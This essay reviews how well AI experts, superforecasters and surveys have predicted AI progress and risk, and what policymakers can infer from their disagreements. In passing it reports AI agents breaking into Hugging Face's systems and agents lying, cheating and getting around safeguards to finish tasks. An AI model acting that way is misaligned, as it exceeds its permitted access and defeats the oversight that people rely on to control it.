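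Even experts who use AI at work can misjudge how it affects their productivity, and so can misinform policymakers who ask them about it. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early that year, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Economists cannot simply replace AI experts as a policymaker's advisers. Some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to learn on the job, adapt to each organization and remove many of the obstacles to their own adoption. Electricity could not do any of this. An economist who uses electrification as a guide is therefore assuming something about what AI will be able to do, and needs technical advice on whether that assumption is sound. Few people know enough about both subjects to make this forecast alone.

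Technical knowledge is least helpful for predicting AI's long-run effects on society. Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 point that, because AGI is still hypothetical, even a detailed understanding of present AI is not enough to say anything with certainty about what AGI will be like. Similarly, an engineer who knew everything about the computers of 1950 would have struggled to predict how smartphones would affect teenagers' friendships.

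Bostrom's point means that experts cannot be certain, but they could still make better forecasts than a minister. How much better depends partly on how AGI is developed. Some researchers expect companies to reach it by enlarging and improving present systems, in which case much of what experts know today will still apply. Others, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think that human-level AI will require a different design, in which case less of that knowledge will apply. A novice therefore cannot tell how relevant the experts' knowledge is without taking a side in a dispute among them.

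Forecasting is also a separate skill, and superforecasters have practiced it more than most AI researchers have. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's views on AGI. Forecasts whose outcomes are already known help somewhat, but they mostly concern short-run questions.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

The long-run forecasts that have most alarmed governments are probabilities of catastrophe, such as a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no one has a sound basis for such numbers. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think people should also ask for evidence when given a probability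 of extinction, and that forecasters cannot adequately support one with past cases, theory or their own judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. They have some choice about who counts as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. There is no comparable record for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have looked to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) or lose control of it.

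A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to much larger asteroids and estimate how large one would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of models that estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. These models rely on much less certain assumptions, and they don't address whether people would lose control of AGI.

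Experts might still have better judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone could offer, such as that an AI might persuade people to hand over critical systems. They conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about extinction better than other people's. If so, experts have no advantage over policymakers in judging the risk of extinction.

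Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, such as elections, is weak evidence that she can forecast extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely detects someone who exaggerates rare dangers. Under the squared-error score, a forecast of 1% for something that does not happen receives a penalty of only 0.01² = 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Someone who says 1% whenever the true risk is one in a million overstates the risk by a factor of 10,000, but her score is barely worse for it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

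This is a strong objection to relying on any particular figure, but it does not show that the risk is small. If the experts have no basis for saying 10%, a minister has no basis for saying 0.1% either, and she still has to decide whether to spend money on reducing the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what a government can justify to its citizens. If it stops companies from releasing their models openly, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an expert's unexplained number provides one. They also accept that resemblance to past cases is a matter of degree, which makes their objection weaker for less extreme questions. For example, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so anyone estimating the risk of further break-ins now has at least one real case to study.

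Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the most influential models for forecasting AGI, responded to them in *Science and speculation* in May 2026. She is far more worried about AI than they are, but has more sympathy for their position than most people who share her worry. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumors about where the defendant was on the night of the crime even though a rumor can be good evidence. Science also excludes some good evidence and arguments, partly to guard against bias, so it often reaches the truth later than some individuals do. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. His argument was speculative, but the emissions did warm the planet, and by Cotra's estimate scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus.

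Cotra does not conclude that governments should base policy on speculation, because she thinks relaxing the expectation that policy rest on science would more likely lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI regulation. But she fears that AI is changing too fast for science to keep up. When METR's researchers tried to study the tools of late 2025 as they had studied the earlier ones, the experiment no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

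She still thinks scientists might agree on enough, soon enough, to justify serious technical standards. People once debated whether anyone would let AI agents use the internet or run without supervision, and those questions are now settled. Researchers can also study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards to complete their tasks. They can therefore learn something about later systems from present ones, and Bostrom's point is somewhat weaker than it was in 2009.

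Arrhenius's example shows that a speculative forecast can be right, but it doesn't show how an official could have known that at the time. DeFranco and Biersmith recall that when railways were new, some people thought that riding a fast train, or watching one go by, could disturb the mind, and there was talk of requiring six-foot walls around the tracks. Those fears were speculative too, but Arrhenius at least had a physical theory about how carbon dioxide traps heat, and other scientists could check his calculation. No one who estimates the probability of human extinction by AI has a comparable theory. His case therefore gives an official good reason to listen to speculative warnings about AI, but little reason to adopt the probabilities that come with them.

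## How well experts have predicted AI progress

A policymaker who cannot follow an expert's reasoning about AI can still check whether the expert's earlier forecasts came true. In Goldman's example, a layperson who doesn't know how astronomers predict eclipses can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted date. If an astronomer is repeatedly right, he probably knows what he is doing. Prizes, clear explanations and the respect of colleagues are weaker evidence, since someone can have all three in a field where nobody can predict far ahead.

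Forecasters can't build a track record until their forecasts come due. Someone who makes 20-year forecasts will learn the results of one or two in a career, and a single success could be luck. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He later won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics, but a government that planned its schools around his forecast would have been wrong by decades.

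Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Recent predictions also closely resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

People who published a date for human-level AI may not have been typical of their field. A researcher who expected it in 200 years, or had no idea when to expect it, had little reason to publish a forecast. But when an official heard in 2012 that human-level AI was about 20 years away, that same forecast had already been wrong at least once.

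### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer test, because its organizers wrote the questions in advance and put them to both experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, covering nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

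Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
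| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a low probability for one outcome does not prove that a forecaster was wrong. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these four were not independent. They all resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who failed to foresee it would have done badly on every row.

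In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts were less surprised by what happened than the superforecasters, but the climate experts' forecasts were further off. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. These climate results make it harder to conclude that the AI experts understood AI better. They may have seen something that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been more enthusiastic about their subject.

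Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the best direct support for the claim that experts forecast better than the people who would defer to them, though the organizers tested ordinary citizens, not policymakers with staff.

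However, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do). But an expert who wants a minister to plan for a departure from the trend should be able to explain why the trend will change.

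Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, though even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. The median helps because high and low guesses offset each other. Suppose that five people predict that a model will score 30, 45, 50, 70 and 80 on a test, and it scores 52. Four of them are off by at least seven points, but the median is off by only two. This works only when people err in different directions. If nearly everyone guesses too low, as most of the forecasters did about AI, the median will be too low as well.

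The institute also wanted to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, so it sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on the dangers facing humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Policymakers therefore cannot use these scores to choose between the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The test was weak because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and most participants were about equally accurate, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

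### Surprises since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025, after many of those surprises, but its members still underestimated progress on several questions. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

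The test that showed five years' expected progress in a few weeks had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still too low, but much of the apparent leap comes from using so few problems.

The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to explain away. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved when the panel began. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for the motion of fluids can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal AI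 system produced the proof.

Ten weeks later, AI helped solve a second one. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

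The experts did fairly well at predicting whether the event would happen by 2040. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% for something that happens scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Their timing was much worse. If they had spread their 60% evenly over the 15 years to 2040, they would have given about 4% to each year, and so only about 5% to a solution by September 2026. A government that had planned on this forecast would have expected the event but overestimated how long it had to prepare.

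OpenAI's own researchers were surprised too. The company set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said afterward, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Even the people who develop a new model may have to try it to find out what it can do.

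### Time horizons

METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. This has become a closely watched measure of AI progress, and experts have made several forecasts of it that outsiders can check. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled professionals take to complete it. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that estimates the agent's probability of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

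A model's 50% and 80% horizons differ widely, so anyone who compares a forecast of one with a measurement of the other could be wrong by a factor of five. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. In less than three weeks, the measured horizon had risen by most of the amount that the median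 expert had expected over eight months.

The experts' forecast was almost exactly what the old trend implied. With a doubling every seven months and 8.4 months left in the year, that trend would have given

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours.

The estimate was sensible, but it looked too low within weeks because progress had sped up. The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, but even the old, slower trend would reach it in autumn 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend.

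METR's most recent results are for 50% horizons, the length of task that models can complete about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon has reached 27 hours for public models and doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours isn't directly comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours, which is an 80% horizon. But METR has found that the two kinds of horizon grow at similar rates, so the 80% horizon has very probably passed 3.4 hours since May.

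In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, a new Anthropic model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative." In November the figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast may have been better than her correction.

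The measurements are also less exact than they look. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model that made Cotra change her mind, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using before the November update. How fast time horizons are growing is better established than how long they are. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changes by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

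Equal steps on METR's scale are not always equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolated from the early part of the trend was relying partly on a period when progress was easier.

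### Benchmarks and the world outside them

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they come with clear instructions, usually have automatic scoring, and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. Its November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

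How much this matters for forecasts is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If he is right, an expert could forecast benchmark scores perfectly and still badly mislead a labor minister about what AI can do in an office.

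A survey of forecasts for 2025 suggests that people find AI benchmarks easier to predict than AI's effects on the world. The newsletter AI Digest collected the forecasts around the beginning of that year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later published an analysis of them. Nearly three-quarters of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but mostly five years or less, so they were not a panel of leading experts. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

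| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
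| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good overall, though the median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on that benchmark from 2% to about 24%. Guesses made before the announcement tended to be too low and those made after it somewhat too high, so the median fell between them.

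The respondents did worse on the economy and public opinion. Although they were unusually convinced of AI's importance, they expected the three companies' revenue only to more than triple, and it grew more than sixfold from the figure they were given. Part of the error came from that figure, which was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that typical growth assumptions would have fallen well short even with a correct one. The respondents also overestimated public concern about AI.

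Respondents were overconfident about revenue. Many gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer, but only 57.7% of the revenue ranges did. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so respondents were slightly too cautious.

The respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. They thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, and it raised both. They saw only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it raised that one too. Many had reasoned that AI was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat, and had overlooked how much it could help a beginner with known ones. A security official who relied on their forecasts would have been less prepared for one of the risks that matter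 most to her.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not help decide between long-run views.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Most of the best-documented errors about AI capabilities since 2022 have been underestimates. But the full record also contains too many overestimates for policymakers to safely assume that progress will be faster than experts predict.

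In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals have continued to train and hire radiologists. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if his prediction covered only image analysis, a health minister who had cut training places on his advice would have made a serious mistake.

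Company leaders have made bolder claims with closer dates. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that may have been true of some teams at his company, but it was not true of programmers in general. Both men knew a great deal about their technology, but they spoke as if its wider use would keep pace with their engineers' work.

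Forecasts of capabilities can also be too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding some fairly strong arguments that progress that year would be very fast, and might bring a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by that summer, but commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the best score was about 75%.

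The later history of *AI 2027* shows how hard it is to draw lessons from one missed forecast. By August 2026, even the most bullish of the project's forecasters gave only even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call this "very unexpected," calculate that it puts the speed-up five months ahead of their original scenario, and return their forecasts to 2027. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. An official who had dismissed the scenario after its early misses would have had to reconsider, and one who adopts the new date may have to as well.

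### Which questions experts have earned trust on

Experts have earned a fair amount of trust on what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two, at least on tasks with clear right answers. They forecast much better than the public, and they have been right that progress would continue. Policymakers should ask for the median forecast of many experts rather than one expert's opinion, and check it against an extension of the current trend. Where experts expect much slower progress than the trend, as they did for eight-hour tasks, policymakers should ask them why. They should also plan for faster progress than the median forecast, because most of the serious surprises since 2022 have come from progress that was faster than experts expected.

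Policymakers can now get short-run forecasts from AI that are about as accurate as those of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with them in the summer of 2026 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of such forecasts. The comparison depends on adjusting superforecasts from 2024, and it doesn't yet show how well AI can forecast 2040.

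Experts' forecasts of what people will do with AI deserve less trust than their forecasts of what AI can do. Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue, overestimated public concern, and made predictions about radiologists and robotaxis that were far too early. Policymakers therefore cannot correct for these errors by always adjusting in one direction.

There is almost no record of how accurate experts' long-range AI forecasts are, but policymakers can watch how those forecasts change. A forecaster who has taken all her evidence into account cannot expect her next revision to go in a particular direction, because if she could, she should make that revision now. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, and their date for the full automation of labor moved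 48 years earlier, to 2116. One large revision may be a reasonable response to surprising news, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But if the dates keep moving earlier, researchers are probably reacting too slowly to what they see. That would be a reason to expect AGI sooner than the latest median date, though it would not show how much sooner.

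## How divided AI experts are and what a non-expert may conclude

Policymakers can't tell from a median forecast how far apart the experts are. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

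The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have the same median and mean as the survey. An official could accurately tell a minister that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, using the median, or at 16%, using the mean.

Many of the researchers, both optimists and pessimists, thought AI could turn out either very well or very badly. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

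We can estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between researchers. If a minister gives every researcher equal weight, she will put the risk at their mean answer, 16.2%. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its variance, p(1 − p), which here is 0.162 × 0.838 ≈ 0.136. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so disagreement contributes 0.23² ≈ 0.053, or about 39% of the total. The other 61% is uncertainty within the individual answers, so the minister could expect to keep most of her uncertainty even if she somehow learned which researcher to follow.

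### When experts expect human-level AI

Researchers' expectations about timing barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then changed abruptly. In 2016 they gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. Individual forecasts still varied widely in 2023, although Grace and colleagues could estimate the average view more precisely because more people answered. Even so, when asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot."

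In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

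An official could easily overlook the "if." Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An official who heard that "experts expect AGI by 2050" might assume a 50% chance, when the panel's answers imply closer to 40%.

Some forecasters expect superhuman AI far sooner than others do. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

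The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR then estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Even in the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

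Other people who had seen the same evidence were less impressed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on November 27, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

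In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to what the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's findings on how far AI is automating AI research, after largely endorsing the findings themselves in an earlier explainer. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to an AI that is excellent at everything, because AI might still lack data from other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that point.

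| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
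| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

The table makes the division look larger than it is, because the milestones differ and the panel answered half a year before METR made its estimate. Only Kokotajlo and Erdil were answering the same question at the same time. They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan either way. The variance calculation supports them, since disagreement accounts for only about a sixth of the uncertainty of someone who trusts both forecasters equally, if Kokotajlo's figure is 60%.

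### How wording changes the answers

Part of the apparent division among experts comes from how the survey questions are framed. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so researchers should give similar dates for high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, and the full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations. In 2023 their dates were 2047 and 2116, and the gap has been more than 60 years in every round of the survey that Grace and colleagues analyzed.

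They do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgery may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

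A smaller change in how the question was asked also had a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers when a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely it was by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. No one knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore partly a compromise between the two.

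People find very small probabilities especially hard to express. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. That is 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

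The critic also pointed out that the institute had misreported one of its expert panel's results. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. For the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, the average expert predicted 23%. The institute reported this as the probability that the scenario would happen.

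Two panelists could both answer 23% while expecting different things. One could be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The other could see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expect no one to. She would also answer 23% if she reported the average share she expected. In the same way, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report in December 2025, but one of the report's authors defended the question itself because predictions about what the panel will say can be scored and rewarded.

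The critic objected mainly to the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one included a lot of progress, such as AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall had no option closer to their view. The report's author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Experts may therefore disagree about 2030 partly because they disagree about what AI can already do.

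Estimates of AI risk also depend on how bad an outcome has to be to count. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates for two different kinds of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over five years. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if no one took further precautions. Among the five most severe risks, they gave the highest figure to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

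| Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | By late 2030 | 21.5% |
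| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |

An official could truthfully tell a minister that experts put the risk of an AI disaster at 2% or at 62%. The minister should check whether the experts answered the same question before asking why they disagree.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

She may have done this and still face two experts who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to decide which one to trust more: the arguments they make against each other, the agreement of other experts, the judgment of people qualified to assess their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

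Novices struggle to evaluate experts' arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only an expert can tell whether they are true. A minister, for example, cannot judge whether a shortage of data outside AI research will hold AI back. But she can notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman thinks answering objections in this way can be a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished speaker may only appear to know more.

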